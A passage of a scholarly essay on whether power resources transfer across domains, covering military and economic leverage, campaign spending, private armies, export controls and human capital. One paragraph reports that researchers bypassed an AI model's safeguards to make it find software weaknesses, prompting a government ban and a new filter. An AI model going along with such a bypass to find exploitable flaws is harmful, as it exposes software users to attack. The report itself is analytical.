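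Skill is not on his list, although it is central to the paradox of unrealized power. Those who blame the paradox on poor conversion treat skill as separate from resources, so a skilled actor can do well with whatever resources it has. Baldwin treats skill as another resource, so the analyst must ask what the skill is for and on whom it works. For example, a general who excels at tank warfare may not know how to win a village's support.

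Yet some skills seem useful wherever there are other resources to manage. Baldwin notes that people use money with varying degrees of skill, so even the most fungible resource depends on skill. Linkage depends on it even more, because someone has to notice that German dollars and American soldiers could be part of the same bargain and persuade both governments to accept it. If Art is right that force often works through linkage, a negotiator who is good at finding such bargains has a skill that applies to almost every issue area. But she still needs to represent someone who has soldiers, dollars or something else that the other side wants.

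## Tests of whether military and economic strength transfer

Baldwin put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that power resources transfer, and several researchers have since tested how far military and economic strength do. In all of these tests, it is hard to tell which of the two helped a country get its way, because a country with a strong army usually has a large economy too.

### Military primacy and economic gain

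Supporters of a large American defence budget often argue that military primacy brings economic rewards. Drezner (2013), in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*, reviewed the research on three ways it might.

Drezner examined three ways that military strength might bring a country economic gains. He found that it attracts investors looking for safety, but only up to a point, so a country that is already safe gains little extra investment by becoming far stronger than everyone else. He also found that allies pay their protector or favour it in trade when two superpowers compete, but much less when there is only one, perhaps because they pay more for protection when they have someone to fear. West Germany's payments to the United States in the 1960s fit that pattern. Third, a dominant military power might discourage wars and help keep world trade open, which would benefit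 all trading countries, including the dominant one. Drezner found the best evidence for this third way, but he gives military strength only a supporting role in it and thinks much of the benefit disappears if the leading country's economy declines.

Maass and Norrlof answered Drezner in *Correspondence* (2014), an exchange of letters. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme on foreign policy, the case against Drezner is that military primacy brings open trade, foreign investment, the global reserve currency, leverage in bargaining and direct contributions from allies. The reserve currency is a weak item on this list, because central banks already held dollars on a large scale in the 1920s, some twenty years before the United States became the dominant military power. Direct contributions are a stronger one, although the clearest examples come from the Cold War, for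 which Drezner accepts the point. Neither side can test the rest cleanly, because the United States has led the world in both arms and wealth since 1945, and nobody can observe the same country with only one of these advantages.

### Trade barriers and the fear of attack

Drezner's three routes do not include intimidation. A government might keep its tariffs low because it fears a stronger country, even if that country never makes a threat. Cooley (2020), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Power*, built a model to estimate how much this fear affects trade policy.

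In the model, every government wants to protect its own firms and to sell freely abroad. Any government can attack another, and the winner forces the loser to trade freely. Let V₀ be what the attacker gets under the target's present trade policy, V₁ what it would get if the target traded freely, and c the cost of the war. War pays if

V₁ − V₀ > c.

Only the attacker knows c, but everyone knows that c tends to be lower when the attacker spends much more on its military than the target does. If the target raises its trade barriers, V₀ falls and war becomes more tempting. The target therefore keeps its barriers lower than it would like and gives better terms to the countries most able to attack it.

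Cooley fitted the model to military spending in 2011 and to his own estimates of trade barriers, which include regulations and subsidies as well as tariffs. Roughly speaking, the model attributes protectionism towards everyone to a government's preferences, and better treatment of goods from well-armed countries to fear. Cooley found that military superiority brings better terms. He also calculated that governments would protect their firms much more if none could coerce another. World trade was worth 63% more at 2011 levels of military spending than in this hypothetical case.

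The direction of the effect is more reliable than that figure. The model puts the chance of a war between the United States and China at 33.3%, falling to 5.9% if China were less protectionist, so it probably exaggerates how readily governments fight over access to markets. Cooley's estimate also changed from 63% in his April 2020 slides to 60% in his October slides. In April he found that military strength weakens with distance, but in October he reported that it does not.

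More seriously, the model leaves out ordinary trade bargaining. In a simpler comparison of 56 pairs of governments, Cooley found that a government that outspent the other on its military came closer to the terms it could have imposed by conquest. But countries with large armed forces tend to have large markets, and a small country may offer them good terms to keep selling there, which the model would treat as a result of fear of attack.

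### Nuclear weapons and demands on other states

Nuclear weapons are easier to separate from wealth, because many rich countries have none. A government can threaten another to stop it from acting (deterrence) or to make it change what it is already doing (compellence). Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, tested whether nuclear weapons help with compellence. Their data cover 210 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the status quo, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*.

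Nuclear states' coercive threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such a threat works if the challenger can seize what it wants or can punish the target without serious consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons do neither well. A navy can occupy a disputed island, but a nuclear bomb would destroy it and turn much of the world against the attacker.

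Matthew Kroenig reached a different result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal issue. He used a long-established dataset on international crises and found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. In a post on Duck of Minerva, he called this finding strong and unambiguous. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, counts the two articles among the most widely discussed statistical studies of the question.

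Both results could be right, because they measure different things. In Kroenig's data, a state can achieve its goals by refusing a demand and keeping what it has, which is deterrence rather than compellence. He also compares which side has more nuclear weapons, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann look at whether the challenger has any. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* describes a reanalysis of Sechser and Fuhrmann's data that adds the balance between the two arsenals. Since 1945, states without nuclear weapons had succeeded with 16 of 69 threats (23%), and the reanalysis also found that nuclear states as a group did not differ significantly from this. But it concluded that the balance between the arsenals is fundamental to who succeeds.

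Another contributor to Duck of Minerva pointed out that the share of threats that succeed may also be the wrong measure. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons demands one island and has a 25% chance of getting it. After building a bomb, it demands four islands, again with a 25% chance. Its success rate has not changed, but it can expect to gain four times as much.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps overlook how states get into crises. A government that can see it is outmatched will usually avoid the quarrel, so the crises that do occur are between well-matched states, and nobody can predict the winner from their weapons. A large nuclear advantage should help when a demand comes as a surprise, because the target has had no chance to stay out. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate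 of nuclear compellence at 30%.

If Downes and Glaser are right, the record of crises understates the value of nuclear weapons because it leaves out the states that gave way before a crisis began. In that record, nuclear weapons look much less useful for extracting concessions than their destructive power would suggest. None of these studies tests whether nuclear weapons help in negotiations about something other than security, such as fishing or tariffs.

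### Trade dependence and military alignment

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman made the classic case that trade gives a country political power. A country that buys a large part of a smaller country's exports can threaten to stop buying them. Hirschman thought the smaller country's exporters, who have a strong interest in good relations, could become a "commercial fifth column" that presses their government to give way. His main example was Germany in the 1930s, which bought more and more of south-eastern Europe's raw materials and drew the region's governments into its sphere of influence.

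In *On the fungibility of economic power*, Ross (2019) objects that Germany was also rearming. German military spending rose by more than 700% between 1933 and 1935, and annual production of military aircraft went from none to 1,823. A government in south-eastern Europe therefore had two reasons to please Berlin, and Hirschman could not tell which one motivated it. Rearmament was also the main reason Germany wanted so many raw materials, so its market power and military power grew together. Ross finds the same flaw in later work on Russia and its neighbours, and in a study of countries that traded heavily with the United States and voted with it at the United Nations.

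Separating the effects of trade and force requires small states that depend on one great power's market while another great power is militarily stronger around them. Ross found three in East Asia: Malaysia, Singapore and Australia. He measured dependence by exports to China, including Hong Kong, as a share of the exporter's GDP in 2014, and compared this with exports to the exporter's next-largest market. Rank alone is a poor measure of dependence, because China was also Japan's largest market but took exports worth only 3.6% of Japan's GDP, against 2.9% for the United States.

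| Country | Exports to China, % of GDP | Exports to next market, % of GDP | Military balance nearby | Direction of security policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia | 16.5 | 4.2 (Japan) | US dominant | Closer to US |
| Singapore | 12.1 | 4.7 (US) | US dominant | Closer to US |
| Australia | 5.8 | 2.9 (Japan) | US dominant | Closer to US |
| Taiwan | 32.9 | 11.8 (US) | China gaining | More accommodating to China |
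| South Korea | 12.2 | 5.0 (US) | China gaining | More accommodating to China |

Malaysia, Singapore and Australia, the three states where the American navy dominated the surrounding waters, expanded their military cooperation with the United States as their exports to China grew. Malaysia received 15 to 20 American naval visits in 2005 and more than 30 in 2013. Singapore agreed to host American warships, and Australia agreed to host up to 2,500 marines. Taiwan and South Korea adjusted their policies to suit China, but China's military power near them was also growing, so these cases, like south-eastern Europe in the 1930s, can't show whether economic strength alone caused the change.

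Australia is the most informative case because it had the kind of exporters Hirschman described. By 2014/15, China was buying about 80% of Western Australia's iron ore exports. Mining executives advised the foreign minister, Bob Carr, not to antagonise China. He resisted their advice, and defence cooperation with the United States continued to grow. Later events also support Ross. China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020, but in 2021 Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help.

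Three countries are a small sample, and all three were already security partners of the United States. Ross does not discuss Thailand, which exported more to China relative to its GDP (9.3%) than Australia did, although the American market was a closer second for Thailand than for Australia. His test is also demanding, because changing sides between great powers is about the largest concession a small state can make. Ross himself suggests that dependence on China's market may be enough to deter Taiwan from declaring independence, though not to make it accept unification.

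Ross concludes that military power is more fungible than economic power, but his cases support only half of this claim. They show that trade without superior force did not change alignments. They do not test whether superior force alone does, because every state in his cases that faced superior Chinese force also depended on Chinese trade. For that half of the claim, he relies on earlier work, including Art's.

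Ross accepts, however, that a country can convert economic strength into military strength, as Germany did within a few years in the 1930s. He expects China's growth to change the region's security order by increasing its military strength, rather than through the appeal of its market.

### Trade dependence and diplomatic contact

Ernest Liu and David Yang looked for a smaller effect in many more countries. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measure how much more one country depends on another's goods than the reverse. For each sector s, let a be the share of country B's imports that come from A, and b the share of A's imports that come from B. Let ε be the sector's trade elasticity, which is high if buyers can easily switch to another supplier. A's power over B is then the average across sectors of

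(a − b) / ε.

Suppose B buys 60% of its chemicals from A, and A buys 10% of its chemicals from B. If the elasticity ε for chemicals is 5, the sector adds (0.6 − 0.1)/5 = 0.1 to A's power over B. The same gap in a sector with an elasticity of 10 adds half as much. Taiwan has considerable power on this measure, despite its modest size, because it dominates semiconductors.

Liu and Yang compared the measure with about 6.7 million diplomatic events from 2001 to 2021 that a computer program extracted from newspapers. The events range from requests for meetings to talks between ministers, and most have nothing to do with trade disputes. When the imbalance between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their contacts rose by 38.4% the following year, or by 18.8% relative to the median. The relationship holds after allowing for differences in GDP and total trade.

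Contacts might cause trade, so Liu and Yang also predicted each imbalance from a country's imports before 2000 and later changes in its suppliers' exports to the rest of the world. The predicted imbalances had the same effect. It was stronger for goods that are hard to replace, as one would expect if the fear of losing supplies leads governments to negotiate.

But a meeting does not show that either government conceded anything, and Liu and Yang say they cannot assess what came of the contacts. One rise in contact between Thailand and Japan came in 2011, when the Thai prime minister sought a Japanese visa for her exiled brother. Iacoviello (2025), in *Discussion of "International Power"*, notes that the measure for the United States and Saudi Arabia jumps for both an arms deal and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He adds that American power over many Western countries comes from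 NATO and foreign aid rather than the trade balance.

The evidence is better on when governments try to coerce others through trade. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines 45 decisions to do so. The deciding country had the advantage in 32 of the 36 cases in which it started the dispute, but in only 3 of the 9 in which it retaliated. So governments mostly start trade disputes with partners that depend on them, though the figures do not measure how often they get what they want.

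Such power also tends to wear away. Liu and Yang found that when an election in one country worsens its relations with another, the second country adjusts its trade, mainly by importing less from its new adversary. Frieden (2026), in *The Cost of Geoeconomic Coercion*, points out that Russia, China and Iran responded to sanctions by investing in substitutes for the goods they could no longer buy. A government that cuts off supplies also gives its other customers reason to doubt its reliability.

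### Security guarantees and the EU–US trade deal

The United States now links trade to other matters more openly than it used to. Frieden and Lake (2026), in *The New Political Economy of U.S. Trade*, describe how the second Trump administration used tariffs against both allies and adversaries for purposes unrelated to trade. One purpose was to halt Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for plotting a coup. Brazil's supreme court convicted him anyway in September 2025.

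The July 2025 trade agreement between the European Union and the United States may be a case of linkage in the other direction, with military protection giving leverage over tariffs. The EU accepted an American tariff of 15% on most of its exports, half of what President Trump had threatened, and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. The following day the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the deal was also about security and Ukraine. European governments relied on American forces for their defence and on American weapons for Ukraine, so they had reason to fear that a trade dispute would spread to security.

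This is evidence that the negotiators were thinking about security, but it does not show that security changed the terms. The agreement does not make American protection conditional on tariffs, and officials defending an unpopular deal have a motive to mention security. The United States is also the EU's largest export market, so the threat of a 30% tariff alone might have been enough to produce these terms.

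Comparisons with other countries give mixed evidence on whether dependence on American protection kept the EU from retaliating. Switzerland is outside NATO and hosts no American troops, yet in November 2025 it too settled for a 15% tariff, after three months at 39%. China, which also does not depend on American protection, retaliated in April 2025 and obtained a truce the following month. The EU's market is closer in size to China's than to Switzerland's, so its failure to retaliate is some evidence that dependence held it back.

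The table gives a rough judgement of how well strength transfers in each direction.

| Direction | Strength of transfer | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military primacy into investment and trade | Weak beyond a basic level of safety | The country also leads economically |
| Fear of attack into lower trade barriers | Probably real, size unknown | The weaker state thinks an attack is possible |
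| Nuclear weapons into concessions | Disputed | A much larger arsenal, or a demand that comes as a surprise |
| Protection into economic concessions | Strong in West Germany in the 1960s, uncertain in 2025 | The ally fears an attacker and cannot defend itself alone |
| Trade dependence into military alignment | Weak | No stronger power protects the dependent state |
| Trade dependence into diplomatic contact | Moderate | The goods are hard to replace |
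| Economic strength into military strength | Strong | The country has several years |

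## Turning private wealth into political and coercive power

A government with a large economy can build a strong army in a few years because, unlike a billionaire, it can tax people and lawfully recruit soldiers. A private person can buy almost anything that is for sale, but votes and laws mostly aren't, and the state is usually the only lawful buyer of an army. Someone who wants to turn a fortune into political power therefore has to buy things like advertising or a lobbyist's time and hope they lead to the votes or laws he cannot buy directly.

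### Votes

A campaign can turn money into attention through an ordinary market, by paying television stations, printers and canvassers. It cannot count on turning that attention into votes, because the people who see its advertisements owe it nothing and can vote as they like.

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors also prefer candidates who are likely to win anyway. To separate the two effects, Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared US House elections in which the same two candidates met more than once. A challenger's personal appeal is roughly the same both times, so it does not explain why her vote rises when her spending does. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, brought a challenger only about a third of a percentage point of the vote, roughly a tenth of what earlier studies had suggested. One drawback of the method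 is that voters in a rematch already know both candidates, so they learn less from advertising. Some estimates for Senate races are higher.

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts, so a candidate's popularity cannot distort the result. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments and ran nine more. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election, although they had much less evidence on television than on doorstep visits, calls and mail. Persuasion did work in a few cases where the campaign made an unusual effort to identify persuadable voters. According to Kalla and Broockman's (2017) summary for campaigners, the group Working America used early experiments to identify such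 voters, which in one state brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

The estimate of zero does not apply to primaries or ballot measures. In a general election most people vote for their usual party, but in a primary or a referendum they cannot choose by party, so campaigns can change more minds. Recent contests only partly fit this pattern.

| Spender | Contest | Approximate sum | Result |
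| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Bloomberg | Democratic presidential primaries, 2020 | $1 billion | Won only American Samoa |
| Elon Musk | Presidential and congressional elections, 2024 | $290 million | Donald Trump won |
| Musk and groups he funded | Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2025 | Over $20 million | Lost by 10 points |
| Musk | US Senate seat in Texas, 2026 | Over $200 million | Lost by 10 points |
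| Opponents of a wealth tax | California ballot measure, 2026 | $378 million | Won by 5.6 points |

Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, lost the kind of contest where persuasion should work. His advertising worked at first, and he rose from low single figures in national polls to about 15% in three months. Then he did badly in his first televised debate, where his money could not help him, and withdrew two weeks later.

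Nobody can tell whether Musk's money changed the result in 2024. It is clearer what he got from Trump, who put him in charge of cutting federal spending and staff. Musk had great power over federal agencies for a few months, but it did not extend to Congress, which in July 2025 passed a tax and spending bill he had publicly attacked. In Dahl's terms, his power was large but narrow in scope, and it depended on Trump's goodwill.

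By mid-October 2026, Musk had given $445.6 million to Republican causes for that year's elections (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). Nearly half of it went to help Ken Paxton in Texas, which Trump had carried by double digits two years earlier. Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico. But Talarico's campaign was raising far more from donors than Paxton's, and outside groups backing Paxton accounted for less than half of the advertising in the race, so Musk's money may only have helped Paxton keep pace with Talarico's spending. The money also gave Talarico a campaign theme. In one advertisement, he stood in front of a wall of televisions, each playing an attack that Musk had paid for (Gioino, 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*). Baldwin's point that an asset can become a liability applies to money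 too.

The AI industry spent less. Its super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million into races for 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its main donors are the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the president of the AI company OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The AI company Anthropic backs it, but Anthropic's own donations went to an associated nonprofit that may not spend them on elections.

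The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores without getting a candidate who shared its views.

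Both networks then largely avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most the industry spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

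Heavy spending was more successful in California, where voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that opponents contributed more than ten times as much as supporters, though the opponents' total includes spending on two related measures. Opponents also had the support of the state's Democratic governor and only had to keep the law as it was. Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups can seldom pass a ballot measure by spending heavily but are better at defeating one. The union behind the tax plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), so the billionaires may have to pay for another campaign.

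Political committees often claim much better results than these. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups modelled themselves on, advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a certain winner does not change who is elected, but it may earn the winner's gratitude, which may matter more to a donor.

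### Policy

Political donations in the United States are remarkably small compared with the value of the policies they might buy. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) took it up again. American defence firms and their employees gave about $13 million to candidates and parties for the 2000 elections, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts that year. If an extra dollar in donations reliably brought a firm even ten dollars in profit, firms would give far more. Legal limits were not holding them back, because only about 4% of donations from the committees of firms and other groups were near the maximum.

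The three economists conclude that donations buy little. Most of the money came from individuals in modest sums, and the economists think people give to campaigns much as they give to charities, because they like to take part. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, an earlier version of the article, reports that only one in four previous studies supported the idea that donations buy legislators' votes. Firms tend to give to legislators who already agree with them. After allowing for each legislator's own leanings and constituents, the economists found little relationship between money and votes.

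Recorded votes, however, are a poor place to look for favours, because they are the most public thing a legislator does. A donor may want one clause in a long bill, or may want to keep a proposal from reaching a vote. Money does seem to buy access. In 2013 a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told this. A meeting lets donors explain what they want, though it doesn't guarantee that they get it.

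Courts have also relaxed campaign finance rules since 2003, and super PACs date from 2010. Yet political giving is still puzzlingly small compared with federal spending. By Mesa's count, the 20 largest donors put roughly $2 billion into federal races for 2026, while the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that the views of Americans on middle incomes made almost no difference to policy after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did.

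Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes influence policy. Omar Bashir showed that, for this reason, the statistical model could miss real influence by average citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those, a small advantage. Gilens and Page can answer that a group has no power of its own if it gets what it wants only because richer people want it too, and Dahl's definition supports this answer.

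Neither side's figures provide much evidence about large fortunes, because "affluent" here means people near the 90th percentile of income. A household needed about $146,000 a year, in 2012 dollars, to reach that level.

Jeffrey Winters argues in *Oligarchy* (2011) that the very rich agree on little except keeping their wealth, and that they can do this without controlling the government. They can pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists, whom Winters calls the income defence industry, to work on it full time, while ordinary taxpayers are busy with their own jobs. These services are legal and easy to buy, and most voters find the details too dull to follow. In 2007, the 400 Americans with the highest incomes paid 16.6% of their income in federal income tax, although the top rate was 35%, mainly because Congress taxed investment gains at only 15%.

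Winters's argument fits the result in California better than the one in Texas, because the Californian billionaires were defending their own wealth, while Musk was trying to choose a senator. But the rich are not always responsible for their low taxes, since many people who will never own much stock believe that taxing the rich discourages investment. And even when the rich do succeed in protecting their wealth, that does not show they could get their way on abortion or war.

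### Armed force

In 1919, Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. A rich person can hire bodyguards, but the government would normally stop him from hiring a brigade.

Two cases show how little wealth helps its owner against a state that uses this monopoly. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and controlled the oil company Yukos. He financed opposition parties and publicly challenged President Vladimir Putin about corruption. That October, armed agents arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in prison. Most of Yukos's assets went to the state oil company Rosneft. Jack Ma, the founder of China's Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later the authorities halted the sale of shares in his payments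 company, Ant Group, which had expected to raise about $34 billion. He gave up control of Ant in 2023.

Money could not protect either man from force. Their wealth was largely in things the state could reach, such as oilfields, licences and shares in companies under its law. Strictly speaking, their cases do not test whether money converts into force, because neither man had tried to buy an army.

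The English East India Company converted commercial wealth into force. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and Charles II later allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers. It began by hiring soldiers to guard its trading posts. In 1757 its army of about 3,000 defeated the much larger army of the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after the company conspired with one of his commanders and with local bankers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could then use the revenue to pay soldiers to conquer more land, which it could also tax. By the early 1800s its army had some 200,000 men.

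The East India Company had its home government's permission to fight, whereas Khodorkovsky and Ma were opposed by their own governments. The Mughal empire had also been breaking up for decades, so no strong state in India could stop the company, and many experienced soldiers there were for hire. Trading profits paid for the first troops, and taxes for most of the later ones. The company therefore had to turn money into force only on a small scale before the force began to pay for itself.

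Private owners of armies still needed the state's permission to keep them. Parliament tightened its control over the East India Company from 1773, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 the British government took over its territory and army. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman who ran the Wagner mercenary company, had tens of thousands of fighters in 2023, but the Russian state had supplied much of the money and let him recruit in prisons. He led a mutiny that June and died in a plane crash two months later.

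### Blocked exchanges

The philosopher Michael Walzer gave a general account of such limits in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He calls a good dominant if its holders can use it to get many other kinds of goods. Money tends to become dominant, and societies resist through what Walzer calls blocked exchanges, which are bans on exchanging money for certain things. His list of things that Americans may not buy or sell includes human beings, votes, verdicts, public offices and exemption from military service.

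During the American Civil War, a man drafted by the Union in 1863 could pay $300 to avoid serving. Many people thought this outrageous, and in New York the draft set off days of deadly riots. Congress ended this option for most men in 1864, but they could still hire substitutes.

The ban on buying votes works better than most, partly because the secret ballot prevents a buyer from checking how the seller voted, so he has little reason to pay. The ban on buying offices has a well-known gap. An American president may not sell an ambassadorship, but presidents of both parties have made large donors ambassadors, and a prosecutor can prove almost nothing if nobody states the bargain.

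Walzer thinks that people block an exchange when it conflicts with what a good means to them, but they do not always agree on that meaning. Whether someone wants to limit campaign spending, for example, depends on whether they see it as buying influence or as speech. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court let the government limit donations to candidates but not what people spend independently on their own political messages. A billionaire can therefore give a candidate only a few thousand dollars directly, but can spend $200 million through separate groups to help the same candidate.

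Walzer's account is also about what societies forbid, but much of the evidence above shows money failing where its use was legal. Bloomberg legally bought all the advertising he wanted, but Democrats preferred other candidates.

### The export controls of June 2026

A state can also intervene earlier, by stopping a company from turning its technology into money. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

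The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same weaknesses, but it complied. Over the next two weeks, it trained a filter that blocks the researchers' method in more than 99% of cases, and it promised to give the government broader early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1.

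Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, sees the reversal as a sign that the government could not easily maintain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Conner (2026), writing for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement that followed as a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise says the government's framework for testing new models is voluntary "in name only". Anthropic made the visible concessions, and the government kept the power to impose another ban, though Cody may be right that a long one would have been hard to sustain. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

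Anthropic was one of the richest AI companies in the world and had, by its own account, the best model for finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Neither advantage let it keep selling the models against the government's order, though its technical skill did help it build the new filter that met the government's objection. The government could enforce its order without understanding the models better than Anthropic did, because the company's offices, staff and bank accounts were within reach of American law.

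## How far human skill and intelligence transfer

A government can seize an oil company, but it cannot transfer a surgeon's skill to somebody else. As Becker (1962) observed in *Investment in Human Capital*, nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it. The surgeon can sell only her time, so what she gains from her skill depends on how many kinds of work it suits and how many employers offer that work.

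### General and specific skills

Becker, an economist, distinguished general from specific human capital. General human capital is worth as much to other employers as to the present one. A doctor who trains at one hospital is as useful at another. Specific human capital loses value when the worker leaves. An office manager may know whom to ask when an invoice is stuck, but no other firm would pay for that knowledge.

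Becker used this distinction to predict who pays for training. Suppose a course makes a worker €500 a month more productive at any firm in her industry. Other firms will offer her €500 more, and her employer has to match them or lose her. The employer gains nothing from the course, so it will not pay for it. The worker pays instead, usually by accepting a lower wage while she learns. With specific training, neither side wants to bear the whole cost, because the firm would lose its investment if she quit and she would lose hers if the firm dismissed her. Becker therefore expected them to share both the cost and the gain.

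He also saw that the same skill can be general in one place and specific in another. If a region has only one large employer, nearly everything its workers learn is specific in practice, because they have nowhere else to use it.

His prediction about general training does not fit the evidence well. Loewenstein and Spletzer found that American employers often pay for training that looks general, such as outside seminars and business school courses. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, offers an explanation using the example of a small Silicon Valley software company whose managers had to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms wanted each of these skills, but hardly any wanted all three in the same proportions.

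In Lazear's model, every skill is general, but each job weights skills differently. Let A and B be a worker's amounts of two skills, and λ the weight that a job gives to A. Her value in that job is

λA + (1 − λ)B.

Suppose A is tax law, B is programming, and a worker has A = 2 and B = 8. In a job with λ = 0.2, she is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. If she moves to a job with λ = 0.7, she is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8, which is 44% less, even though her skills haven't changed. A colleague with 5 of each skill would be worth 5 in both jobs, so he is more versatile, but the first employer would still prefer her.

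The worker in this example knows her mix of skills would be worth less elsewhere, so she is unwilling to pay for all her training, and the firm has to contribute. She would lose less in a large labour market, where she would have a better chance of finding another job with λ close to 0.2.

### What job changers lose

To measure such losses, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, followed more than 100,000 German workers through social security records from 1975 to 2001. They also used surveys in which employees reported which of 19 tasks they did, such as repairing machines, keeping accounts or teaching. They treated two occupations as close if they combined these tasks in similar proportions. Baking is close to cooking, and the most distant move in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker.

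In the records, people mostly move between similar occupations, and make fewer distant moves as they gain experience. Gathmann and Schönberg calculated that a university graduate who lost a job after ten years in the same occupation would earn 12.3% less in a similar occupation (closer than 90% of the moves people make) and 30.1% less in a distant one (farther than 90% of moves). They used workers whose plants had closed, so the losses are less likely to merely reflect employers dismissing their worst staff. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the new occupation suits the worker less well, so the true losses are probably larger.

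Even in the distant occupation, the graduate would keep more than two-thirds of the old wage. Part of the wage pays for education and general experience, which are useful almost everywhere. But in the published version of the study, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) attribute up to 52% of wage growth to skills that transfer only to similar occupations.

The losses may also come from using less skill, not just from the distance between the jobs. A banker who becomes a labourer does both kinds of switching at once. Poletaev and Robinson found in *Human capital specificity* that the wage losses of displaced American workers followed changes in their mix of skills more closely than changes of industry or occupation, and that a change in skill mix usually meant a large drop in the skills the new job required. Christopher Huckfeldt found in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022) that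 the cost of losing a job in the United States falls mainly on workers who end up in less skilled occupations. Some of them might have kept most of their earnings if they had found an employer willing to use their skills.

### Why intelligence is general and training is narrow

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to every score. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on a test is

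score = a × g + s,

where a is how strongly the test depends on the general factor and s is whatever is peculiar to that test, including practice. If the scores and g are measured in standard deviations, and what is peculiar to each test is unrelated to g and to the other test, the correlation between two tests is the product of their values of a. A vocabulary test with a = 0.8 and a test of rotating shapes in the mind with a = 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and found a general factor again and again, along with narrower abilities such as memory and spatial reasoning.

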